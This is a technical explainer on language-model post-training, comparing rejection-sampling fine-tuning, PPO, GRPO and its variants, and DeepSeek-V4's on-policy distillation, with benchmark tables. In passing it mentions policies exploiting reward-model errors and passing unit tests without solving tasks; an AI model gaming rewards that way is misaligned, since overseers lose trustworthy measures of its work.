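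OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021) improved a model's answers by filtering them, without further training the model. After SFT on human demonstrations, the model answered questions by searching the web. When a reward model chose the best of 64 answers from the 175-billion-parameter version, people preferred the chosen answer to the plain SFT model's answer 68% of the time. With PPO against the same kind of reward model instead, they preferred the new answer only 58% of the time. Adding PPO to best-of-64 selection helped little.

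*WebGPT* offers several explanations for why best-of-64 outperformed PPO. With 64 attempts, the model could visit many more websites and judge afterward which information was useful. The reward model was trained mostly on SFT and best-of-$n$ answers, so PPO may have exploited its errors more easily. PPO also needed tuning, and it made the model's answers less varied, which leaves less to choose from. Best-of-64 also has an advantage in the comparison, because it generates 64 times as much text for every question a user asks. Fine-tuning on the selected answers moves that extra generation into training.

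Zelikman and colleagues applied rejection-sampling fine-tuning to reasoning in 2022. They gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples and had it write out its reasoning for each training question. They fine-tuned the original model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, then repeated the process, using the new model to write the reasoning. The final model scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. GPT-J fine-tuned to give only the answer scored 60.0%, and a model 30 times larger, fine-tuned the same way, scored 73.0%.

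The loop stopped improving once the model could solve no new training questions, so the team added a step called rationalization. When the model failed a question, they gave it the correct answer as a hint and had it write reasoning that led to that answer. They then removed the hint from the training example. This lets the model learn from questions it failed, though the reasoning may justify the answer without showing how to find it. The ordinary filter can also let through poor reasoning. CommonsenseQA has five choices per question, so reasoning that ends in a random guess passes one time in five.

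Dong and colleagues applied the method to human preferences in April 2023. In RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), a reward model picks the best response to each prompt, and each round of fine-tuning starts from the latest model rather than the original.

In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) called their version for mathematics RFT. They first fine-tuned Llama models on the school math problems in GSM8K, then sampled 100 solutions to each training problem. They removed solutions with wrong answers or wrong calculations and kept one of the remaining solutions for each distinct list of equations. They then fine-tuned the pretrained model again on the original and new solutions.

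| Starting model | Accuracy after SFT | After RFT | Correct solutions per problem | Distinct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 35.9 | 41.7 | 53.3 | 5.25 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.6 | 47.5 | 60.8 | 5.19 |
| LLaMA 13B | 43.0 | 49.1 | 62.5 | 5.26 |
| Llama 2 13B | 50.0 | 54.8 | 71.6 | 5.29 |
| LLaMA 33B | 54.6 | 54.5 | 88.7 | 2.78 |

The largest model produced the most correct solutions but did not improve when trained on them. It had fitted the training problems so closely that it kept producing the same few solutions. Variety seems to matter more than quantity, since training on all the correct solutions, including duplicates, gave about the same accuracy as training on only the distinct ones. With a higher sampling temperature, the 33-billion-parameter model produced more distinct solutions, reaching 4.77 per problem.

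Pooling solutions from several models worked better still, giving about 13 distinct solutions per problem and raising LLaMA 7B to 49.3%. Solutions from the smaller models also improved the 33-billion-parameter model. For LLaMA 7B, however, part of the gain may come from imitating stronger models.

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) describes two related methods. ReST (Gulcehre et al., August 2023) alternates between sampling from the current policy and improving it on those samples with offline reinforcement learning. ReST-EM (Singh et al.) runs a few rounds of sampling, filtering by correctness and fine-tuning.

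### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta had already used the method for Llama 2 Chat, a widely released model. In 2023, it trained five successive RLHF versions of the model as new batches of human comparisons came in. Until the fourth version, it used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning, with a reward model choosing the best response to each prompt. After that, it also applied PPO to the fine-tuned model before sampling again.

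Meta described the two methods as a choice between breadth and depth. Rejection sampling generated many responses to each prompt, all from the policy as it was at the start of the round. PPO generated only one response per prompt but updated the policy before generating the next batch. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated responses for rejection sampling. The smaller models trained on its selected responses, so they were also learning from a stronger model.

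Meta trained the third version only on responses from the second, and it got worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best responses from all earlier versions to the training data and reported, without giving figures, that this solved the problem. It also had to readjust the sampling temperature as training went on. For a model that had been through RLHF, the best temperature for drawing 10 to 100 samples was 1.2 to 1.3, above the normal 1.

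For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta dropped PPO and used SFT, rejection sampling and DPO. Its stated reason was that more complex reinforcement learning algorithms tend to be less stable and harder to scale. Meta had the means to use PPO, since it had run the algorithm on a 70-billion-parameter model a year earlier.

### RAFT, GRPO and PPO on the same problems

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) measured how much GRPO gains over training only on correct responses. They trained two models on Numina-Math, a set of about 860,000 mathematics problems with known answers. In each iteration, the current policy generated four responses of up to 4,096 tokens for each of 1,024 problems. The team tuned the batch sizes and learning rate for every method.

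The comparison includes plain RAFT and RAFT++, which adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem at temperature 1. "REINFORCE" here uses rewards of 1 and −1 and no baseline.

| Method | Uses wrong responses | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | no | 52.3 | 25.9 |
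| RAFT++ | no | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | yes | 48.8 | – |
| REINFORCE | yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

On the Qwen model, plain RAFT scores about the same as PPO, and RAFT++ about the same as GRPO. The table gives no margins of error, so a 0.2-point difference means little. Most of the improvement over the starting models evidently came from reinforcing correct answers, which all the methods do in some form.

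RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed down after about 100 iterations and GRPO overtook it. The likely cause is that the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its choices are, fell much faster under RAFT++, and progress slowed once entropy was low. When the upper clipping limit was raised from 1.2 to 1.28 on the LLaMA model, entropy fell less and RAFT++ improved in later training. Training on wrong responses, as GRPO does, therefore seems to help mainly by keeping the policy from settling on a few solutions too early.

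Clipping also mattered more than in the experiments of Ahmadian and colleagues, who could turn it off without harm. RAFT with the ratio but no clipping did worse than RAFT with neither. The gradient of the ratio is the ratio times the gradient of the log-probability, so the more probable a token becomes, the more strongly the next update raises its probability. If every response in the batch is correct, there are no negative advantages to counteract this. Xiong and colleagues suggest that large ratios are rare but do damage when they occur.

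They then examined why GRPO beats REINFORCE by changing one part at a time on the LLaMA model. Removing the prompts with only wrong responses gave the largest improvement in training reward. Removing the prompts with only correct responses did little, and dividing by the standard deviation added almost nothing. They conclude that GRPO's advantage comes mostly from ignoring prompts that the policy fails every time.

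That conclusion applies to the gap between GRPO and REINFORCE, not to the gap between GRPO and RAFT++, because RAFT++ also ignores prompts with only wrong responses. It also depends on the rewards. With a reward of −1 and no baseline, training on a prompt with four wrong answers pushes down the probability of all four without indicating a better answer. With a reward of 0, the same prompt would have no effect. Subtracting the group's mean reward also gives these prompts zero weight, yet it did not improve the reward, which does not fit the conclusion. The experiment shows that these prompts can do harm under REINFORCE, but not that ignoring them fully explains GRPO's results.

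### Fine-tuning on samples drawn once

Chaudhry's study gave a very different result. It trained Qwen3-4B-Base on problems that start from a range of whole numbers, apply a series of steps such as "keep the multiples of 7" or "multiply by 3", and finish with an operation such as a count or a median. A program generated the problems and checked the answers. Both methods used LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole network.

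Training used three sets of prompts. One had 100 easy problems, and another had 100 of mixed difficulty. The third contained the 73 mixed problems that the starting model had solved in one to seven of eight attempts. RFT sampled 192 responses per prompt from the starting model and trained on the correct ones for several passes. GRPO took 300 steps, each with eight new responses to each of eight prompts. On the first two sets, that comes to 19,200 responses for each method. Chaudhry searched over nine combinations of settings for RFT on each set and used one existing recipe for GRPO. Accuracy on 300 new problems, averaged over three runs, was as follows:

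| Training prompts | RFT | GRPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 |
| Mixed | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |
| Sometimes solved | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 |

The starting model scored 67.3%, so RFT hardly improved it. These scores are for the most probable response. For responses sampled at temperature 1, RFT raised accuracy from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%, but a control run that rewarded only the answer's format raised it to 60%. GRPO reached between 70% and 77% on the same measure.

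GRPO's gain came largely from the hardest third of the test problems. On those problems, the starting model scored 29%, the RFT models 23 to 30% and the GRPO models 41 to 58%. RFT had little chance to learn from hard problems, because it kept every correct response and the starting model solved easy problems far more often. In the mixed set, 34 of the 100 prompts were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 kept responses, or about 18 per hard prompt compared with 112 for each other prompt. Five prompts had no correct response.

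GRPO corrects this imbalance automatically because it gives large advantages to rare successes and none to problems the policy always solves. During the run on mixed prompts, the share of groups with equal rewards rose from under 30% to between 61% and 70%, so the remaining signal came from problems the policy still sometimes failed.

Chaudhry had predicted that RFT would recover most of the gap if it trained only on problems that the model sometimes solved. Instead, RFT scored 2.7 points lower than when it trained on the full mixed set. Removing the prompts that are useless to GRPO did not help, perhaps because the easier of the remaining prompts still supplied most of the responses.

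Sampling again during training helped somewhat. In three rounds of RFT on the same 73 problems, each round after the first used responses from the latest model. Accuracy rose to 70.1%, recovering 3.2 of the 10.9 points. This gain is uncertain because scoring the same model on a different machine could change the result by up to 2.3 points, and the repeated version also trained on more responses.

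GRPO's 8-to-11-point lead is better supported. Its responses were longer and more often hit the length limit, which counted as a failure. Even if every cut-off RFT response counted as correct and every cut-off GRPO response as wrong, GRPO would still lead by 6 to 8 points. On a separate set of harder problems, so many GRPO responses were cut off that Chaudhry draws no conclusion. As in the DeepSeekMath experiments, GRPO made the model more reliable but did not extend the range of problems it could solve. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, the starting model solved 98 and the GRPO models about 96.

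### Why the two studies differ

The age of the samples is probably an important part of the answer. Xiong and colleagues used new responses from the current policy in every iteration. Most of Chaudhry's RFT runs used only responses from the starting model, and the repeated version refreshed them only twice. DeepSeek's 2024 experiments on a 1.3-billion-parameter model isolate this factor more directly. Fine-tuning on correct responses from the current policy performed about as well as using the starting model's responses at first, but clearly better later in training. GRPO did better than both, so fresh samples closed only part of the gap.

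RAFT also had 860,000 problems available, so it could keep training on new ones. Chaudhry's RFT made two to eight passes, depending on the settings, over responses to at most 100 problems. Once the model has fitted those responses, further passes teach it little, whereas GRPO can produce new solutions to the same problems.

The form of the update also matters. RAFT++, which uses the clip, matched GRPO. Plain RAFT is closer to Chaudhry's method, and it trailed GRPO by 4.0 points on the Qwen model and 2.5 on the LLaMA model even with fresh samples. On the 73 selected problems, Chaudhry's GRPO runs also used more responses than RFT did (19,200 compared with 14,016), but this cannot explain the similar gaps on the other two sets.

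The results are therefore compatible. Filtered fine-tuning came close to GRPO when it used fresh samples, many problems and a limit on each update, and fell well behind when it used a few problems and one set of samples. Chaudhry tested only one synthetic task and one 4-billion-parameter model, and did not test RFT with new samples at every step or with a limit on the number of responses kept per prompt. Such a limit would have stopped the easy problems from crowding out the hard ones. RAFT with a reward model already has this limit, since it keeps one response per prompt regardless of difficulty.

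## What else was removed, and what was added

DeepSeek-R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5, two reasoning models released in January 2025, were trained without a critic. They were also trained without a reward model that scores every step or a tree search over possible continuations, though both techniques had looked promising for long reasoning. Later that year, other teams removed parts of GRPO, but by 2026 some developers had built a good deal of new machinery around the simplified algorithm.

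### Reward models for single steps

A program that checks the final answer gives only one reward for a solution that may be thousands of tokens long. It also gives full reward to faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, which in principle solves both problems. In DeepSeek's 2024 experiments with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, GRPO worked better with step scores than with a single score at the end.

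DeepSeek tried process reward models again while developing R1 and gave them up. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to decide whether a step is correct. Models label steps unreliably, and human labeling does not scale. The policy also learns to exploit the reward model's errors, as it does with other trained reward models. The process reward model was good at choosing among finished responses, but in large-scale reinforcement learning its benefit did not justify the extra computation.

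Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, object to judging intermediate steps. A critic would penalize a step that contains an error, because the error lowers the chance of success. But a model learns to find and correct its errors only if it sometimes makes them, and rewarding only the final answer avoids penalizing errors that the model later corrects. This argument is not conclusive, because an accurate critic would also credit the step that corrects the error.

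### Tree search

The precedent for tree search was AlphaGo and AlphaZero, the game-playing programs from DeepMind. They combined a network that proposes moves with a search that looks ahead. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes how to adapt this method, Monte Carlo tree search, to text, with reasoning steps in place of moves:

1. Starting from the prompt, follow the most promising branch of the tree, with some preference for branches that have had few visits.
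2. At the end of the branch, have the language model write several possible next steps.
3. Use a value model to estimate how likely each one is to lead to a correct answer.
4. Update the estimates along the whole branch and start again from the prompt.

While developing R1, DeepSeek had the model tag its reasoning steps and used a pretrained value model to guide a search for answers. It then trained both the policy and the value model on the results and repeated the process. The search improved answers at inference time, but repeated training did not keep improving the model.

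DeepSeek gives two reasons. First, a chess position has a few dozen legal moves, while a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 or more, so the tree grows far too fast. DeepSeek limited how far the search could expand each node, but the search could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. Second, the value model guides every step of the search, and it was hard to train one accurate enough to keep improving.

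A long response can partly replace a separate search, because the model can try an approach, detect that it fails and try another within the same text. Du and colleagues therefore trained Kimi k1.5 on responses of up to 128,000 tokens and treated length as the search budget. The model scored 77.5% on AIME 2024, close to R1's 79.8%.

GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, gained little from repeated attempts that could not build on each other. In DeepSeek's figures, taking the most common of 64 separate answers raised its accuracy on the same competition from 9.3% to 13.4%.

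These are developers' accounts of what did not work for them. DeepSeek gives no measurements for either failed attempt and says both approaches may still be workable. The attempts were also made early in the project, when even plain reinforcement learning on a 7-billion and a 16-billion-parameter model had brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. If DeepSeek tested step scores or tree search on those models, the failures are weak evidence against the methods themselves.

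### Learned reward models for checkable answers

R1 used programs to compute the rewards for its reasoning tasks. Kimi k1.5 kept a learned reward model even in mathematics, but made its task easier by providing the reference answer. The reward model had to decide whether the two answers matched, which is difficult for a simple program when they are $a^2-4$ and $(a+2)(a-2)$. Du and colleagues compared a conventional reward model, which outputs a single score, with one that reasoned in writing before giving its verdict. The first was right in 84.4% of cases and the second in 98.5%, and they used the second.

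*DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, avoids the difficulty by changing the problems. A language model rewrote competition problems so that every answer was an integer. If the original answer had the form $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, the new answer was $a+b+c$. This produced 17,000 problems whose answers a very simple program could check.

Verifiable rewards replaced learned reward models for only part of R1's training data. General requests still needed learned reward models, so DeepSeek trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 preference pairs and one for safety on 106,000 labeled prompts and responses.

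### Division by the standard deviation

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a share $p$ of correct responses, each correct response gets an advantage of

$$\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

If one response in 64 is correct, its advantage is 7.9. If 32 are correct, each correct response has an advantage of 1. Without division by the standard deviation, these advantages would be 0.98 and 0.5.

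| Correct responses out of 64 | Advantage of a correct response, GRPO | Same, without division | Average size of all 64 advantages, GRPO | Same, without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.94 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 2.65 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 56 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| 63 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

*What Broke & Why* describes the result as a formula that favors nearly decided prompts over contested ones, which is true of the single unusual response but not of the group as a whole. The average advantage is still four times as large for the half-solved prompt as for the prompt with one success. Without the division, it would be sixteen times as large.

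The division also changes what the algorithm maximizes. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), GRPO with large groups and no clipping maximizes $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the success rate $p$. The slope of this function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1%. A small increase from 1% therefore counts about five times as much as an equal increase from 50%. This extra weight may be desirable for hard problems, but problems the model already solves 99% of the time get it too.

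In March 2025, Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), which removes both the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and the division by response length. Removing the first makes the updates smaller. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that the update from a lone correct response shrinks by a factor of about 3 in a group of 8 and up to 10 in groups of 64 to 128. Any comparison with and without this division therefore has to control for step size. DAPO kept the division by the standard deviation, and Xiong and colleagues found that it made almost no difference on a LLaMA model.

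### Division by length

GRPO averages the loss over each response's tokens, so each token counts for less in a long response than in a short one. Training therefore penalizes long wrong answers less per token and reinforces short correct answers more. As a result, wrong answers can keep getting longer as training continues.

Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead, so every token in a response gets the full advantage regardless of the response's length. Its developers report that this kept wrong answers from growing longer without reducing accuracy, and that a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 43.3% on AIME 2024. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so tokens in long and short responses have equal weight.

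Some teams added a length term to the reward. In Kimi k1.5, the shortest correct response to a prompt gets a bonus of 0.5 and the longest loses 0.5, with the others in between. Wrong responses can lose points for length but never gain any for being short. DAPO doesn't penalize responses of up to 16,384 tokens. Beyond that, it subtracts a penalty that grows steadily to 1 at the limit of 20,480.

### The KL penalty and the reference model

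The KL penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text the reward model was trained on. A program that checks answers is not limited to that kind of text, and a model that learns to reason at length has to move far from its starting point, so DAPO drops the penalty. DeepSeek kept it for R1 but made it very weak.

Without the penalty, training doesn't need a reference model. By the earlier count for 7-billion-parameter models, GRPO with a checking program needs 126 GB of memory, and dropping the reference model lowers this to 112 GB. That is the same as SFT, apart from activations and the memory used to generate text.

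The penalty can still be useful when the policy can exploit the reward, as when a program can pass unit tests without solving the task. DAPO tested only math problems with integer answers, where the reward is unusually hard to exploit.

### Symmetric clipping

With the usual $\epsilon$ of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage can become up to 20% more probable before the clip removes its gradient. A token at 1% reaches that limit at 1.2%, while a token at 90% never reaches it because its probability cannot rise by 20%. The clip therefore mainly limits increases in the probability of unlikely tokens, including those that begin a new approach to a problem. In DAPO's first experiments, the policy quickly became so predictable that some groups contained nearly identical responses.

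DAPO raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8, because a looser lower limit would let unlikely tokens vanish. The small increase compounds over batches. If a token's probability rises as far as the clip allows each time, it takes 22 batches to get from 1% to 50% with the old limit and 16 with the new one.

### What DAPO's changes were worth

The DAPO team trained Qwen2.5-32B on 512 problems per batch, with sixteen responses to each. They added their changes to plain GRPO one after another and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem.

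| Version | AIME 2024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | – |
| Ignore responses that hit the length limit | 36 | 6 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 | 2 |
| Penalize responses near the length limit | 41 | 3 |
| Weight all tokens in a group equally | 42 | 1 |
| Replace groups with equal rewards | 50 | 8 |

DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning on the same base model had reached 47, with twice as many steps.

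Changing how overlong responses were treated and replacing uninformative groups contributed 17 of the 20 points, and the changes to clipping and length normalization contributed the other 3. The gains also depend on the order in which the team made the changes. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a gain of 1 to 3 points is less than one problem, and another training run could easily give a different result. The table has no row for the KL penalty, so it does not show what dropping it contributed.

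In dynamic sampling, DAPO's name for replacing uninformative groups, the policy keeps generating responses until every prompt in the batch has both correct and incorrect ones. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) explains that the remaining groups overstate the model's success rate on hard problems. If the model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, groups of eight with at least one success have an average success rate of 17.6%. But the discarded groups would have added nothing to the gradient, so if prompts arrive at random, the filter increases the number of useful groups in the batch without changing the average direction of the update.

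Dynamic sampling requires generating more responses. In Chaudhry's run on mixed prompts, all responses eventually got the same reward in 61 to 70% of groups, so filling a batch at that stage would take about three times as many responses. The DAPO team argues that the slowest responses in a batch determine most of the waiting time, and reports that its run reached the same accuracy sooner with dynamic sampling. However, DAPO did best with dynamic sampling switched off in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), which trained models on a number puzzle and tested them on other reasoning tasks.

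### Which changes hold up on other models

Later studies tested many of these details together. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) tried them on base and instruction-tuned Qwen3 models of different sizes. Weighting all tokens equally helped the base models but did little for the instruction-tuned ones. Training without a critic outperformed both GRPO and DAPO with only two techniques, this equal weighting and a standard deviation computed over the whole batch instead of each group.

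*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare such choices. For each recipe, it fitted an S-shaped curve of accuracy against compute, which separates the accuracy a run will eventually reach from how fast it gets there. The methods of normalization and loss averaging mostly affected speed. Some other choices changed the final accuracy, including numerical precision. The programs that generate text and train the policy compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and more precise arithmetic in the output layer raised the estimated final accuracy from 0.52 to 0.61. The resulting recipe, ScaleRL, followed its predicted curve in a run of 100,000 GPU-hours.

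JustRL (December 2025) returned to nearly plain GRPO, with fixed settings and a single stage of training. The only refinement it kept was the raised clipping limit. Its two 1.5-billion-parameter models averaged 54.9% and 64.3% on nine mathematics benchmarks, and training used about half the compute of more elaborate methods. Adding a penalty for overlong responses made the results worse, although a similar penalty had helped DAPO. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because JustRL started from models that had already learned to reason from a stronger model's solutions, while DAPO started from a base model.

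Raising the clipping limit has the best record. It helped Qwen in DAPO's experiments and LLaMA in those of Xiong and colleagues, and JustRL kept it while discarding almost everything else. Dropping the KL penalty has also worked repeatedly for mathematics. Whether to divide by the standard deviation seems to matter little. The best way to handle response length depends on the starting model.

Whether skipping SFT before reinforcement learning works depends even more on the starting model. DeepSeek's early 7-billion and 16-billion-parameter models began to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer, and did not improve. Yet Qwen2-Math-7B, also trained by DeepSeek without SFT, reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version, so size alone does not explain the failures. Liu, Chen and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5 base models already answer questions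 much like a chat model, which suggests that they learned some of what SFT teaches from their pretraining data.

### On-policy distillation in DeepSeek-V4

R1 had shown that a small model may learn more from a strong teacher than from its own reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-32B scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The same base model scored 72.6% after only SFT on 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared with R1. This is ordinary distillation, in which the student imitates finished responses. Its weakness, as with SFT generally, is that the student never practices continuing its own text.

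On-policy distillation addresses this weakness, and DeepSeek made it the last main stage of training for its V4 models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a pipeline that first produces a set of specialists, for areas such as mathematics, coding, tool use and instruction following. Each one goes through SFT and then GRPO with its own prompts and rewards. DeepSeek also trains separate specialists for three levels of reasoning effort, with different length penalties. One model then learns from more than ten of these specialists:

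1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The specialist for that kind of task reads the student's response and computes, at every position, how probable it finds each possible next token.
3. The student's parameters move so that its own probabilities come closer to the specialist's.

The student $\pi_\theta$ minimizes a weighted sum of KL divergences from the specialists $\pi_{E_i}$:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big).$$

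The student learns from its own mistakes, as in reinforcement learning, but it gets a correction at every token instead of a single reward at the end.

Suppose only two tokens are possible at some position. The student gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the teacher 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence is

$$0.6\,\ln\frac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4\,\ln\frac{0.4}{0.1} = 0.31.$$

A method that needs less compute uses only the token the student generated. The advantage is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for that token to the student's. Here that gives +0.41 for the first token and −1.39 for the second. These advantages fit directly into existing reinforcement learning software, but they vary a lot from sample to sample. DeepSeek reports that they often made training unstable, so it computes the divergence over the whole vocabulary instead.

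That takes considerable engineering. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, storing one teacher's probabilities for a million-token response would take 200 GB. DeepSeek instead stores the teacher's internal vector at each position and recomputes the probabilities from it when needed. Ten teachers as large as V4-Pro would take 8 TB even at four bits per parameter, so their weights stay in shared storage until a batch needs them. The system sorts the examples by teacher so that only one teacher's output layer has to be in GPU memory at a time.

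*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a compromise, available in open software, that keeps only the teacher's most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one.

DeepSeek's previous pipeline, used for DeepSeek-V3.2, had a single stage of reinforcement learning that covered many kinds of task together. DeepSeek replaced that entire stage with distillation, which it says avoids the loss of skill that often comes with mixed training or with merging the specialists' weights directly. Its description of the method gives no measurements to support this claim.

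Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, in a similar way, using specialist models as teachers and their token probabilities as a reward at every position. A simpler process is still possible. The Allen Institute trained Olmo 3 by taking one model through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in turn.

### Simpler optimizer, larger pipeline

DeepSeek-V4 also dropped the conventional reward model for tasks that a program cannot check. The policy itself grades responses against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its answers. This removes a separate network and, according to DeepSeek, most of the need for human labels. However, a model that grades its own responses could miss the same errors it makes when writing them.

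The surrounding software has grown too. V4's specialists learn to use tools by running commands in isolated test environments, and one cluster manages hundreds of thousands of these environments at once. When other jobs interrupt a response as it is being generated, the system has to resume from the exact token where it stopped. Starting over would bias training toward short responses, because they are more likely to finish before an interruption.

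The algorithm that updates the policy has become simpler since InstructGPT. PPO involved four networks, whereas GRPO with a checking program and no KL penalty needs only the one it trains. Post-training as a whole has not become simpler, at least at DeepSeek. InstructGPT went through SFT, reward modeling and PPO once, while V4 requires SFT and reinforcement learning for every specialist, then a further stage with more than ten teachers.

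Some of this growth comes from expecting models to do more, since InstructGPT did not have to operate software or work through a million tokens of text. The new parts are also easier to separate. A team can retrain the coding specialist without changing the mathematics specialist, whereas in PPO an inaccurate critic immediately affects the policy. But the GRPO loss would be among the easiest parts to write when reproducing V4.

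## Why the simpler methods came when they did

DPO, RLOO and GRPO contain very little new mathematics. Almost every part of them existed by September 2019, when Ziegler and colleagues described the RLHF pipeline for language models, but DPO appeared only in May 2023, and RLOO and GRPO in February 2024. For most of that time, few people outside OpenAI had the models, the data or the motive to work on the problem. Those obstacles don't fully explain why REINFORCE took so long to return. Habit probably also played a part, because researchers had carried PPO over from games and robotics and had read warnings against REINFORCE in older papers.

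### When the ingredients appeared

| Ingredient | Published | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons | 1952 | DPO |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 1992 | RLOO, GRPO |
| Formula for the best policy under a KL penalty | by 2007 | DPO |
| Treating a whole response as one action | by 2017 | RLOO |
| PPO's clipped update | 2017 | GRPO |
| Leave-one-out baseline | 2019 | RLOO |
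| The KL estimate in GRPO's loss | 2020 | GRPO |

In the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues cite four earlier works for the formula that gives the best policy under a KL penalty. The oldest is a 2007 paper on robot control by Peters and Schaal. In 2022, Korbak, Perez and Buckley applied the formula to language models and interpreted it as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. DPO's own contribution was to combine the formula with the Bradley–Terry model, which takes a few lines of algebra.

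Kool and colleagues published the RLOO estimator in 2019, and Ahmadian and colleagues later applied it to RLHF without changing it. They trace the idea of treating a whole response as one action to translation research from 2017. Julia Kreutzer, a co-author of their paper, wrote some of that research.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning came early. Zelikman and colleagues published their version for reasoning in March 2022, the same month as the InstructGPT paper.

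### How long the delay was

The length of the delay depends on the starting point. The table counts calendar months.

| Starting point | To DPO (May 2023) | To RLOO and GRPO (February 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, September 2019 | 44 | 53 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, September 2020 | 32 | 41 |
| InstructGPT, March 2022 | 14 | 23 |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | 6 | 15 |

The simpler methods came years after the first papers on the complex pipeline, but much sooner after it attracted major funding. In 2019 and 2020 the pipeline was a research project at one company, which used it to continue passages in a given style and to summarize Reddit posts. InstructGPT was the first published evidence that it could produce a general assistant, and the large sums and many more researchers came after ChatGPT. DPO appeared six months after ChatGPT, which is about as long as a single research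 project takes. RLOO and GRPO appeared fifteen months after ChatGPT, a gap that is harder to explain by the time needed to write a paper.

Publication dates can also make a method look later than it was. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google were using a simpler algorithm than PPO at about this time. Their paper *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) compared preference labels written by people with labels written by a language model. In the 2024 conference version, they explain that they trained with REINFORCE and a baseline because this was simpler than PPO and still effective. Human raters preferred the policy trained on human labels to the SFT model in 73% of comparisons on Reddit summaries and 64% on helpful dialogue, but the team reports no PPO run for comparison. The baseline came from a trained value model, so the method still needed a second network.

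Google's first Gemma models, released in February 2024, are a less certain case. The host of TalkRL, a podcast on reinforcement learning, recalled a social-media post in which Lambert discussed the use of REINFORCE in Gemma. A version of the technical report *Gemma* (2024) that covers the models' first update mentions only "a novel reinforcement learning algorithm". Other laboratories may have used simple methods earlier without publishing them.

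### An algorithm from games and robotics

RLHF began outside language. In June 2017, Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons of short video clips to train simulated robots and Atari players. OpenAI published PPO a month later and tested it on the same kinds of task. John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper, later co-authored the InstructGPT paper. The people who built the language pipeline therefore had ready access to PPO, working code for it, and its inventor.

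When OpenAI applied PPO to language models, it kept the clipping range of 0.2 and the $\lambda$ of 0.95 that had been used for simulated robots, but changed the discount factor for later rewards to 1. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 as well would have turned PPO's advantages into those of REINFORCE with a learned baseline, so anyone with a PPO program could have tried a much simpler method by changing one number.

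Ahmadian told TalkRL that his study began when he read OpenAI's papers on summarization and WebGPT and could see no reason for using PPO except that it was the standard algorithm in deep reinforcement learning. He thought later researchers had copied the choice from the first papers, and that nobody had stopped to ask whether it was necessary. He expected REINFORCE to beat PPO, but not by as much as it did. The host, who follows the field closely, said he had paid little attention to REINFORCE because it seemed obsolete.

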